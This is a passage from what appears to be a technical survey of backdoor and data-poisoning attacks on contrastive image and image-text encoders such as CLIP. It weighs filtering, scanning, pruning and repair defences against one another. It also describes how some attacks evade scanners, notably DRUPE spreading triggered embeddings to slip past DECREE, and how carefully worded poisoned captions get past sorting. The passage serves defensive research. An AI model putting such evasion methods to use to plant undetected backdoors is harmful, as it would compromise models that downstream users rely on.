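More poison also makes sorting harder. *Better Safe than Sorry* reports that at 0.5% poison, the warm-up could not separate most of the poisoned pairs. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) reports that SafeCLIP then puts over 70% of the clean data in the risky set, which harms accuracy. But a large risky set is normal for SafeCLIP. With 0.05% poison in Conceptual Captions, the safe set starts with 18% of the data and grows by one percentage point per epoch, reaching about 60% by the end of training. A longer run on 1 million pairs brought it to 80% and raised ImageNet zero-shot accuracy from 9.9% to 12.6%, and the patch attack still failed.

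*BadCLIP++* (2026) presents a new attack on image-text models. It reports that SafeCLIP cut the attack's success rate to 0.37% but left a clean accuracy of about 15–20%, which it calls almost unusable. Undefended CLIP models trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions also reach only about 17–19% on ImageNet. If the reported accuracy was measured on ImageNet, it may be low more because of the small dataset than because of the defence. The attack succeeded 97–100% of the time against other strong training-time defences.

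### Captions that look trustworthy

SafeCLIP trusts pairs whose captions fit their images, so an attacker can try to write better captions. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, also moved the trigger from the picture to the text. They paired pictures of boats with captions about other things and added a trigger sentence to each caption. They then trained CLIP models on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions and measured how often a caption with the trigger retrieved a boat picture first. In one version of the attack, they used random captions. In the other, they selected captions whose background details suited their subject and used a language model to write more.

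| Poisoned captions | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.4% | 57.8% | 20.2% |
| Selected and generated | 98.7% | 91.2% | 61.0% |

RoCLIP reduced both versions of the attack by only about a tenth. SafeCLIP reduced the attack by more than two-thirds with random captions but by less than two-fifths with the better ones, so careful wording seems to help poisoned pairs get past the sorting step. Yao and colleagues trained for only 10 epochs, compared with 24 in RoCLIP's own tests and 48 in SafeCLIP's. A short run should favour SafeCLIP, since the safe set has little time to take in poisoned pairs, but gives RoCLIP fewer chances to swap captions.

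Yao and colleagues did not design their attack around either defence. In these papers, only the group that built RoCLIP and SafeCLIP tried adaptive attacks on them. Yang and colleagues tested RoCLIP against targeted attacks between classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, where the nearest caption in the pool could easily suit the attacker. RoCLIP still worked, but they did not try this with a backdoor.

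SafeCLIP tests its defense against an attack that puts triggers on pictures of the target class and keeps the correct captions. This targets the part of the method that trains on images alone, where an image-only backdoor can form. With up to 0.15% of 1 million pairs poisoned, the method put 94.5% of the triggered images in the risky set, and the attack never succeeded against a linear probe. That is encouraging, but most of the image-only attacks described earlier poisoned more of the data, between 0.5% and 1%.

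### Augmentation and distillation without captions

The image augmentations that helped CLIP so much come from SimCLR. Image-only training already uses them, and attacks on it still succeed. A defender can change which augmentations to use, but each change affects some triggers more than others. Blur badly weakened CTRL's faint pattern in tests by Chen and colleagues, but SSL-Backdoor's patch still often worked. Removing random crops stops CorruptEncoder but halves the encoder's accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't know which change to make.

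Saha and colleagues proposed distillation instead. The defender first trains an encoder on the poisoned data, then uses it as a teacher for a new encoder, the student. The student is trained only on a small set of trusted images, and learns to reproduce the similarities the teacher computes between them. No trusted image carries the trigger, so the student gets no examples of the teacher's response to it. But somebody has to vet the trusted images, and a student that learns from only a few of them will be less accurate than one trained on the full dataset.

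### Interrupting the training

*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses the density of poisoned embeddings to identify suspect images during image-only training. It starts with ordinary training on all the data and, after each epoch, searches for images whose embeddings have unusually close neighbours. Some clean images also sit in dense regions, so DIFT compares each candidate with ten trusted images per class and keeps as suspects only those that are far from every class. It repeats the search until the list of suspects stops changing, then adds images with similar embeddings.

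Removing the suspects is not enough, because by then the encoder has learned the trigger. DIFT therefore fine-tunes the encoder to push the suspects apart. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are their embeddings, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\sqrt{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

The first term falls as the average distance between suspect images increases, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the embeddings from growing without limit. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the calculation stable. Training then resumes on the remaining images with the learning rate reset. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, CTRL still succeeded 86.4% of the time against SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

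The table gives their results for SimCLR with 1% CTRL poison. "Filter and retrain" is the DBSCAN method of Li and colleagues.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, filter and retrain | ASR, DIFT | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 2.0% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 0.7% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 5.3% | 50.2% | 45.9% |

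Results with MoCo and BYOL were similar. CIFAR-10 is the fairest test because the poison makes up about the whole target class on the other two datasets. A filter that removes all the poison there also removes the class, which may lower the attack success rate for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

If poisoned images overlap with the target class, as Li and colleagues found, they should be close to that class's trusted images, which makes the distance check puzzling. Zhu and colleagues compare the poisoned images only with clean images from dense regions, which may have trusted images unusually close by. Their theorem to explain the density bounds the distance between embeddings, and the poison affects this bound only through the factor $1 - \gamma^2(1 - 1/C)$, where $\gamma$ is the poisoning rate and $C \geq 1$ is the strength of the backdoor. At $\gamma = 0.01$ the factor is at least 0.9999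 however large $C$ is, so the theorem explains almost nothing about an attack with 1% poison.

The paper reports no adaptive attack. An attacker who could spread out the poisoned embeddings would undermine both the search and the fine-tuning. DIFT also needs a list of classes and ten labelled images for each, which a curator of scraped images may not have.

### Scale and cost

Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT only on small datasets, the largest being ImageNet-100 with images shrunk to 64 pixels. The main tests of RoCLIP used 1 million pairs, and those of SafeCLIP used up to 3 million. Both are less than 1% of the 400 million pairs used to train OpenAI's CLIP.

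RoCLIP makes each epoch about 6% slower, and SafeCLIP adds about 30% to the total training time. These increases are modest for a small model. Huang and colleagues needed about 400 GPU-hours to train one CLIP model on a dataset of 12 million pairs. At that rate, a run on 400 million pairs would take more than 10,000 GPU-hours, and SafeCLIP would add at least 3,000. A pretrainer who suspects poison only after training would have to repeat the whole run.

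The computing time required also limits the evidence. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models at each poisoning level, which Yang and colleagues estimated at 3,200 GPU-hours. To save computing time, Yang and colleagues instead ran 16 targeted attacks on a single model. Their main backdoor test used one target class and 300 test images, so the 0% success rate appears to come from a single trained model.

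## Detecting a backdoor in an encoder that has no classes

Someone who downloads an encoder usually can't filter its training data or retrain it. They have to decide whether to use it with only the finished model and perhaps some images of their own. Backdoor scanners for supervised classifiers try to reconstruct the trigger by checking each class in turn, but an encoder has no classes to check.

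### The smallest pattern for each class

Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean model, making every picture count as a dog takes a large change to the picture. In a model with a backdoor for "dog", a small patch is enough. For each class $c$, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, whose entries run from 0 to 1 and set how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

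$$\min_{m,p}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(h(x'),c)\big] + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1, \qquad x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier $h$ assigns the altered image $x'$ to class $c$. The term $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of replaced pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to mask size. $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

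The search gives one trigger size $s_i$ for each class, and the target class should have a much smaller one than the rest. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index. In the form that Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) give in *SSL-Cleanse*, a paper on scanning encoders, it is

$$A_i = \frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{median}\big(|s-\mathrm{median}(s)|\big)}$$

Suppose the median size is 80 pixels and the median deviation from it is 10. A class with a 20-pixel trigger then has an index of about 4. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its trigger is unusually small and its index is above 2. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. In that case, about 2% of clean classes would cross the threshold, and a clean ten-class model would have about a one-in-five chance of a false alarm.

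Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. For the contrastive models, they trained a backdoored SimCLR encoder, added a classifier and fine-tuned the model on clean data. The table shows the target class's index.

| Trigger | Contrastive | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 0.72 ± 0.38 | 1.47 ± 0.54 |
| Patch | 1.09 ± 0.49 | 4.57 ± 1.28 |

Both contrastive backdoors score below Neural Cleanse's detection threshold of 2. So does the supervised backdoor with the functional trigger, although Li and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse as successful against supervised attacks. A functional trigger changes the frequencies of the whole image, so no small mask can reproduce it. The type of trigger therefore explains part of Neural Cleanse's failure.

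It can't explain the patch result, where the same kind of trigger has an index of 4.57 after supervised training and 1.09 after contrastive training. Attack strength doesn't obviously explain the difference either, because the patch's success rates on SimCLR lie between those of the two supervised attacks. Li and colleagues think the index is lower because the heavy augmentation in contrastive training makes it hard to recover a stable trigger. That is plausible, but the index is relative, so it would also be low if the clean classes of a contrastive model happened to have small triggers.

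### Adding a classifier to scan

Li and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse a classifier that included the target class, but someone who downloads an encoder may not know the attacker's target. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), Feng, Tao and colleagues tested how much this matters. They used BadEncoder to tamper with a CIFAR-10 encoder so that it represented triggered images much like a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. They then trained classifiers on three datasets and scanned each classifier. Zheng and colleagues did the same for encoders poisoned with SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, with the CIFAR-10 class "airplane" as the target.

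| Attack | Index, dataset the attacker aimed at | Index, STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | Index, GTSRB (traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 2.18 (SVHN) | 1.23 | 1.49 |
| SSL-Backdoor | 2.05 (CIFAR-10) | 1.42 | 1.68 |
| CTRL | 1.52 (CIFAR-10) | 1.28 | 1.16 |

Neural Cleanse detected a backdoor only when the classifier used the dataset the attacker had targeted, and then only narrowly. It missed CTRL even in that case. Including the target class among the classifier's classes may not be enough for detection either, since STL-10 has an airplane class and Neural Cleanse still did not flag the SSL-Backdoor encoder. ABS, another scanner for classifiers, gave the same verdict in all nine cases.

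These scanners could be used with zero-shot classification, because a set of class descriptions acts as a classifier that a scanner could go through one class at a time. The defender would still have to guess which descriptions to include, but Feng and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they say the scanners can't be used because there is no classifier to scan.

Another approach is to train a detector on many clean and backdoored models. MNTD, for example, needs 2,048 of each. Feng and colleagues say that creating one backdoored encoder takes 48 hours. At that rate, one machine would take about 22 years to create 4,096 encoders.

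### A pattern that makes embeddings alike

Feng and colleagues' own scanner, DECREE, needs no classes. It relies on BadEncoder pulling all triggered images towards one embedding. Among 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images, the average cosine similarity in a backdoored encoder was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, adding the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

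DECREE therefore looks for the smallest pattern that makes a batch of $N$ unrelated images look nearly identical to the encoder. With $x'$ defined as before, it solves

$$\min_{m,p}\;\lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x_i'),f(x_j')\big) > 0.99$$

DECREE divides the size of the pattern it finds by the largest possible size and calls the encoder backdoored if the result is below 0.1. A clean encoder should need a larger pattern, because no small change sends every image to the same point. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, still runs DECREE with this threshold.

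The pattern DECREE recovers doesn't have to match the attacker's trigger. In one test the real trigger covered 9.8% of the image, and DECREE found a pattern with a relative size of 3.7%. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder learning only part of the trigger. This helps DECREE catch triggers larger than the threshold, including one that covered 19% of the image.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. It caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions about the digit one. They suggest that triggered images cluster less tightly when the target is several captions rather than a single picture. DECREE took 15 to 20 seconds on a small encoder, and 50 images worked about as well as 1,000. The images didn't have to come from the encoder's training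 data, which makes the method practical for someone who downloads an encoder.

However, the test set suits DECREE. BadEncoder's procedure produced 297 of the 333 backdoored encoders, and Feng and colleagues kept only those with an attack success rate of at least 99%. The high detection rate therefore applies mainly to encoders that an attacker has tampered with directly. DECREE also assumes that the trigger is a fixed patch that works on images of every class.

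DECREE's results on image-only poisoning are weaker. It caught CorruptEncoder, with a relative size of about 0.08, but missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, both at about 0.23. Feng and colleagues attribute the SSL-Backdoor miss to an attack success rate below 10% and the CTRL miss to a trigger that covers the whole image. Another reason may be that poisoning need not cluster triggered images as tightly as BadEncoder does. In tests by Dai and colleagues, CTRL's trigger only moderately raised the similarity between images of different classes, yet the attack on SimCLR nearly always succeeded.

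### Clusters in place of classes

SSL-Cleanse, a scanner by Zheng and colleagues, targets the two attacks that DECREE missed. It groups unlabelled images by their embeddings and treats each group as a class. Neural Cleanse's search for an unusually small trigger can then run as it does on a classifier.

The defender first has to decide how many groups there are. A common method is to try many numbers, score how well separated the groups are for each, and pick the number where the curve of scores bends. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, this gave 20 groups. Zheng and colleagues averaged the scores of neighbouring numbers to reduce noise and got 100. The change improved detection accuracy by 30%, to 80%.

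For each group, SSL-Cleanse searches for two triggers that make images from other groups resemble images from this one. If $x_i$ is an image from the group and $x_j'$ an altered image from another, the two searches minimise

$$-\cos\big(f(x_i),f(x_j')\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\cos\big(f(x_i),f(x_j')\big) + \lambda\lVert m\odot p\rVert_1$$

The first penalises the area of the trigger and suits patches. The second penalises its total strength, so it can find a faint pattern that covers the whole image, such as CTRL's. SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder if any group has an unusually small trigger by either measure, using the same threshold of 2. It also uses the recovered triggers to repair the encoder.

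The overlap between poisoned and clean images defeats many filters, but it shouldn't harm SSL-Cleanse. The method relies on the trigger moving other images into the target class's group, which happens in a successful attack.

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean and 600 backdoored encoders, trained with BYOL, SimCLR or MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100. It classified 81.3% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. By the paper's counts, it detected 69% of the SSL-Backdoor encoders and 81% of the CTRL ones. These cases are harder than the ones DECREE was tested on because the attacks were weaker, with average success rates from 32% to 82%.

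False alarms are a serious weakness of SSL-Cleanse, which flagged 74 of the 600 clean encoders, or 12%. If 10 out of 1,000 encoders on a download site had a backdoor, then at these rates SSL-Cleanse would flag seven or eight of the 10, along with about 122 clean encoders. A warning would then be a reason to look more closely or choose another encoder, but poor evidence of an attack.

SSL-Cleanse also needs suitable images. The main tests used up to 10% of the training set, without labels. With 5% of CIFAR-10, it detected only 28 of 50 encoders poisoned with CTRL, compared with 38 when it had 10%. Zheng and colleagues say that the images may come from a different dataset, but a target class that is missing from the defender's images can't form a group. Both test datasets also have a known number of distinct classes. Zheng and colleagues did not test an encoder trained on web photographs, which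 has no correct number of groups to find. In *DEFUSE*, which checks single inputs instead, Chen and colleagues count substitute labels like these groups among the requirements that are hard to meet in practice.

### Spreading out the triggered embeddings

DECREE works only if triggered images have nearly identical embeddings. Feng and colleagues tried to evade it by adding a term to BadEncoder's loss that penalizes this similarity. They trained ten encoders at each penalty weight.

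| Penalty weight | Attack success rate | Relative size of recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 31.0% | 0.276 |

DECREE misses any encoder that scores above 0.1, so an attacker could evade it by giving up about 30 percentage points of attack success. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that DECREE is robust, but a backdoor that works 70% of the time is still dangerous.

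Tao, Wang and colleagues, a group that includes several of DECREE's developers, then found a way to avoid most of that loss. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* presents their attack, DRUPE, which retrains a clean encoder to make the overall distribution of triggered embeddings resemble that of clean ones. It also spreads the triggered embeddings across the region of the target class instead of gathering them at one point.

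An attacker can make triggered images less similar to one another with little loss of effectiveness. If two embeddings each have a cosine similarity of $c$ with the same target and otherwise point in unrelated directions, their similarity to each other is $c^2$. An attack that pushes $c$ to 0.99 therefore makes triggered images about 0.98 similar to one another, and penalizing that similarity directly opposes the attack. But a downstream classifier assigns the label "dog" to a whole region of embeddings. At $c = 0.625$, the similarity between triggered images would be only 0.39, and they could still fall inside that region.

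Tao and colleagues measured an average of 0.39 for DRUPE's triggered images across nine combinations of datasets, compared with 0.31 for clean images and 0.96 for BadEncoder's triggered images. DRUPE's attack success rate averaged 97.7%, compared with 99.0% for BadEncoder, and clean accuracy was within a point. DECREE detected all ten encoders backdoored by each of four other attacks, but none of the ten backdoored by DRUPE.

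Tao and colleagues also considered defenders who know how DRUPE works. DRUPE pulls triggered images towards a few reference images, so those pulled towards the same reference may still end up close together. They told a defender the number of references, three, and ran DECREE separately on three clusters of clean images. This classified 60% of the encoders correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If at least 80% of the defender's images happened to be pulled towards the same reference, DECREE detected nine of ten backdoored encoders.

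The paper argues that such a sample is very unlikely. With $k$ references and $m$ images, the chance that all the images share a reference is about $(1/k)^{m-1}$, or two in ten million for $k=3$ and $m=15$. This figure exaggerates the attacker's safety, because the paper's experiment needed only 80% of the images to match. At least 12 of 15 images would share a reference about once in 1,200 random draws. A defender could repeat a 20-second scan that many times in about seven hours, though each repeat would add another chance of a false alarm. The paper doesn't report a test of repeated scans.

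DRUPE may also leave signs in a downstream classifier. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested five traffic-sign classifiers built on DRUPE encoders, with five runs on each. An existing detector called MMBD recognised the backdoor in 1 of the 25 runs (4%), and an improved version recognised it in 15 (60%). To use this approach, the defender needs a classifier for a task the attacker targeted.

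DRUPE requires control over training, but Noisy Alignment needs only poisoned data. Chen and colleagues say Noisy Alignment is hard to detect with either supervised or self-supervised methods. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* also claims that its attack strongly resists existing defences.

### What cryptography rules out

Each of these scanners fails against some attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no scanner for classifiers can catch every attack, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

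They imagine a client who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company returns a model $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key, with which it can change any input slightly and flip the model's answer. Let $h$ be a model from honest training. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $A$ that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\big| \leq \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

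Here $A$ outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, $n$ measures the strength of the cryptography, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every $k$. Any feasible test then flags clean and backdoored models almost equally often. The paper gives three constructions.

| What the detector can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Any classifier | Nobody can forge a digital signature without the key |
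| The full model and training data | Classifiers built on random Fourier features | A problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which follows from the hardness of certain lattice problems |
| The full model and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA, the search for a faint pattern hidden in random data, is hard |

In the first construction, the backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature. Random inputs will essentially never contain one, so a detector that can only query the backdoored model can't find an input on which it differs from the original. This guarantee covers users of an embedding service, who can't read the weights, but not people who download the encoder, who can read them and might notice the part that checks signatures.

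The other two constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who has the weights. Both apply to models that pass the input through a fixed layer of randomly chosen functions and learn only how to combine the results. The attacker uses the normal training algorithm and data but secretly picks the functions. Distinguishing these functions from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

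Contrastive encoders differ greatly from these models because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box results extend to other popular training algorithms. Their definitions also concern classifiers, although an attacker might be able to build a signature check into an encoder and use it to redirect the embedding.

The proofs show that undetectable backdoors exist, but they don't establish whether a particular attack is undetectable. BadEncoder isn't, because DECREE finds it. DRUPE evaded DECREE, but nobody has shown that detecting DRUPE is as hard as breaking a cryptographic system. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectability. Still, because undetectable backdoors exist, a clean scan can't guarantee in general that an encoder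 from an untrustworthy supplier has no backdoor.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn, provided the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The trigger rule decides which inputs activate the backdoor, and training has to learn it from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's does.

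The theorem fits contrastive learning only loosely. It requires the training inputs to follow the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor must work on, whereas SSL-Backdoor and CTRL put the trigger on target-class images in training and on other images afterwards. Image-text poisoning comes closer to meeting this requirement, because the caption acts as a label. Kaneko's experiments used language models. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule from known examples of triggered inputs, and someone scanning a newly downloaded encoder doesn't have those examples.

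## Removing a backdoor by pruning, unlearning and adversarial repair

A defender who has the weights can try to find the parts of the model that carry the backdoor, then delete or retrain only those. This assumes that the model doesn't need those parts to process clean inputs. The assumption looks doubtful for image-only encoders, which embed triggered images among clean images of the target class. Two pruning tests by Li and colleagues give conflicting evidence.

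### Pruning idle neurons

Fine-pruning, a defence for supervised classifiers, assumes that triggered and clean inputs activate different neurons. The defender runs clean images through the model, records each neuron's average activation, and removes the least active neurons first. A neuron that hardly responds to clean images may serve only to detect the trigger, and removing it should reduce accuracy very little. The original method stops pruning once clean accuracy has dropped by 5%.

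Li and colleagues pruned the last layer before the classifier in CIFAR-10 models that had learned the functional trigger. Removing about 240 neurons from the supervised model cut the ASR to zero with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy. But in the contrastive encoders, ASR and accuracy fell together, and stopping the attack meant removing almost all the neurons, which ruins the encoder.

This is hardly independent evidence of entanglement, although Li and colleagues take it as further evidence. The outputs of the layer they pruned are the embedding itself. If a triggered truck has nearly the same embedding as a dog, it activates nearly the same neurons in that layer, so no choice of neurons to prune there could remove the backdoor and preserve the embeddings of dogs.

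### Pruning oversensitive channels

Channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) looks at the weights of every convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of channels, each of which detects some feature across the image. A channel $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert F(a) - F(b)\rVert \leq L\,\lVert a-b\rVert$$

for all inputs $a$ and $b$. A large $L$ means that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, which is what a trigger needs. CLP calculates an upper bound on $L$ for each channel without using any data. It then removes the channels in layer $k$ whose bound exceeds $\mu_k + u\sigma_k$, where $\mu_k$ is the layer's average bound, $\sigma_k$ measures the spread, and the defender chooses $u$. A lower $u$ removes more channels.

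CLP worked on the contrastive backdoor, which surprised Li and colleagues because researchers generally expect pruning without data to do worse than pruning with it. At $u = 2.4$, CLP reduced ASR from 98.3% to 14.3%, close to the 10% expected by chance, and lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 80.4%.

However, CLP gave good results on the contrastive model only for $u$ between 2.2 and 3.0. The range on the supervised model, 1.8 to 6.5, was almost six times as wide. A defender can't measure ASR without knowing the trigger, so Li and colleagues chose $u$ from the bend in the curve of clean accuracy against $u$. Measuring clean accuracy requires labelled images, even though the pruning itself needs none. The bend fell inside the workable range in this test, but it may not for another encoder.

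Defenders can also use CLP after a filter that misses some of the poison. Li and colleagues retrained an encoder after applying their stricter density filter. Pruning that encoder with CLP reduced its ASR from 43.8% to 12.6% and its clean accuracy from 81.8% to about 79.6%.

### How complete the entanglement is

If the trigger and the class features were completely entangled, CLP could not have removed one and kept the other.

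In any set of numbers, at most a fraction $1/(1+u^2)$ can lie $u$ or more standard deviations above the mean. At $u = 2.4$ this is 15%, so if $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation, CLP kept at least 85% of the channels in every layer. Pruning the rest almost stopped the attack, so the backdoor depended on a minority of channels much more than clean accuracy did.

This is compatible with overlapping embeddings, because different channels can produce similar embeddings. A few oversensitive channels might move a triggered truck into the dogs' region, while many others place real dogs there. Fine-pruning acts only at the end of that process, whereas CLP can interrupt it earlier. The narrow range for $u$ suggests that triggered images and real dogs still share more channels than they do in a supervised model.

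The evidence for this comes from one type of trigger on CIFAR-10. The tests did not include an attacker who keeps the Lipschitz constants small, which someone releasing a tampered encoder could try to do.

### Where a backdoor sits in CLIP

In image-text models, triggered images seem to overlap less with the target class. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted the embeddings of a model backdoored with BadCLIP, an attack that optimises a patch to bring triggered images close to both pictures and captions of the target class. The triggered images formed a cluster separate from the target class, as one would expect if captions work much like labels.

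The type of trigger also affects where in the model the backdoor sits. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), as cited in *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), breaks CLIP's embeddings down into the contributions of its components and finds that patches and whole-image perturbations affect different components. A repair aimed at the components affected by one type of trigger may therefore miss another.

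### Forgetting selected words

*Unlearning Backdoor Threats* (2024) tries to make CLIP forget the link between the trigger and the target caption. It starts with a small set $D$ of suspected poisoned pairs and scores how much each token, a word or part of a word, contributes to the backdoor. Working with tokens avoids having to locate a trigger blended into the picture. The method then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average similarity $S$ between the suspect images $I_i$ and texts $T_i$:

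$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} S(I_i,T_i)$$

The method combines every suspect image with every suspect text to get more training examples, so ten pairs become 100. A later paper on the method, *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024), justifies this by noting that poisoned samples closely resemble one another.

Local token unlearning needs examples of the poison, which a pretrainer may have but someone who only downloads the weights usually doesn't. It also depends on choosing the suspects correctly, because the objective has no term that protects true associations. If $D$ includes a clean pair, the model is trained to forget a correct association.

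### Moving the whole model

Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, don't try to locate the backdoor. Their method, PAR, fine-tunes CLIP on clean pairs while pushing both encoders away from their poisoned state. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder under repair and $\phi_P$ the poisoned original, both with outputs of length 1. For a batch $B$ of clean images, PAR measures

$$S_\phi = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_P(x)\rVert^2 = 2-\frac{2}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi_P(x)\big)$$

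Training raises this distance, and the matching one for the text encoder, until each passes a threshold. It also minimises the ordinary CLIP loss throughout, which restores accuracy. The threshold of 2.15 means an average cosine of about −0.08, so a picture's new embedding is roughly at right angles to its old one. A linear probe fitted to the old embeddings would need retraining.

Singh and colleagues assume that moving the model far enough destroys the false association, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. If both encoders reversed the sign of every number in their outputs, the distance would reach its maximum of 4, but all image-caption similarities would stay the same, including those that make the backdoor work. Only experiments can therefore show whether PAR removes a backdoor.

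The main tests used OpenAI's CLIP models, which were poisoned and then cleaned with 250,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, PAR cut the attack success rate from 99% to 6% for a random-noise patch and from 99% to zero for random noise blended into the whole image. A striped patch still worked 42% of the time and BadCLIP 30%. After CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes with strong augmentation, those rates were 62% and 40%. PAR lowered clean accuracy by three to five points.

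A low ASR on one task may not carry over to another. In ImageNet classification with a vision transformer, PAR reduced the ASR of a backdoor that overlays faint triangles to 15.9%. When Singh and colleagues used the same repaired model to retrieve captions, a caption about the target still appeared among the top five 91.5% of the time.

PAR can also use synthetic images with captions, so the defender doesn't have to vet web data. Against the striped patch on the vision transformer, 500,000 synthetic pairs brought the ASR down to 3.7%, compared with 50.1% for 250,000 real pairs. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 48.0% with the synthetic pairs, compared with 54.4% with the real ones.

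### Reconstructing the trigger

InverTune, the defence by Sun and colleagues, first looks for the attacker's target. It searches for a single perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, without aiming at any class. In a backdoored model, the errors should pile up on the target, because the backdoor offers an easy way to change the answer. InverTune picks the class whose share of predictions rises most:

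$$y_t = \arg\max_y\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

Here $P_{\text{clean}}$ and $P_{\text{adv}}$ are the shares before and after the perturbation. In one test, the share for the target, "mushroom", rose by about 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was about two points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

Like Neural Cleanse, InverTune then searches for a mask and pattern that make the model assign images to this class, but it adds terms that keep the altered image and its embedding close to the originals. The recovered patterns activated the backdoors 76% to 91% of the time. InverTune then compares neuron activations with and without the pattern and retrains only the groups of neurons that react to it. One part of the loss makes these neurons activate the same way whether or not the pattern is present, and another preserves the model's similarities between clean images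 and captions.

The method uses 50,000 clean images and doesn't require knowing the target in advance. But it can choose only from the classes on its list, so if the real target is missing, it can at best find a related class. Sun and colleagues tested six attacks on a ResNet-50 and reduced the ASR on ImageNet to about 1% or less. BadCLIP's ASR fell from 98.4% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. When they skipped the reconstruction and tuned the model against the initial perturbation, which finds the target but doesn't resemble the trigger as closely, BadCLIP still worked 54% of the time.

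InverTune's weak point is its first step, identifying the attack's target class. Wang and colleagues built a BadCLIP variant with "banana" as its target and a trigger spread over the whole image. They ran InverTune with a local patch as its perturbation, and it identified the target as "screen" and left an ASR of 72.6%. When they gave it the correct target and changed nothing else, the ASR fell to 3.5%. InverTune also chose the wrong class for BadVision, an attack with an optimised whole-image trigger, and left an ASR of 55.7%. In the same tests, it did work against two other whole-image triggers, reducing the ASR to 2.0% for a blended trigger and 9.9% for a wave pattern.

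*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies a similar idea to CLIP models adapted to a task by tuning their text prompts. It reconstructs a perturbation for each class, takes the most anomalous one, and fine-tunes the model to give the correct label when that perturbation is present. This brought the ASR below 10%. The defender needs the weights and a small labelled set of clean images from the task.

### Asking another model

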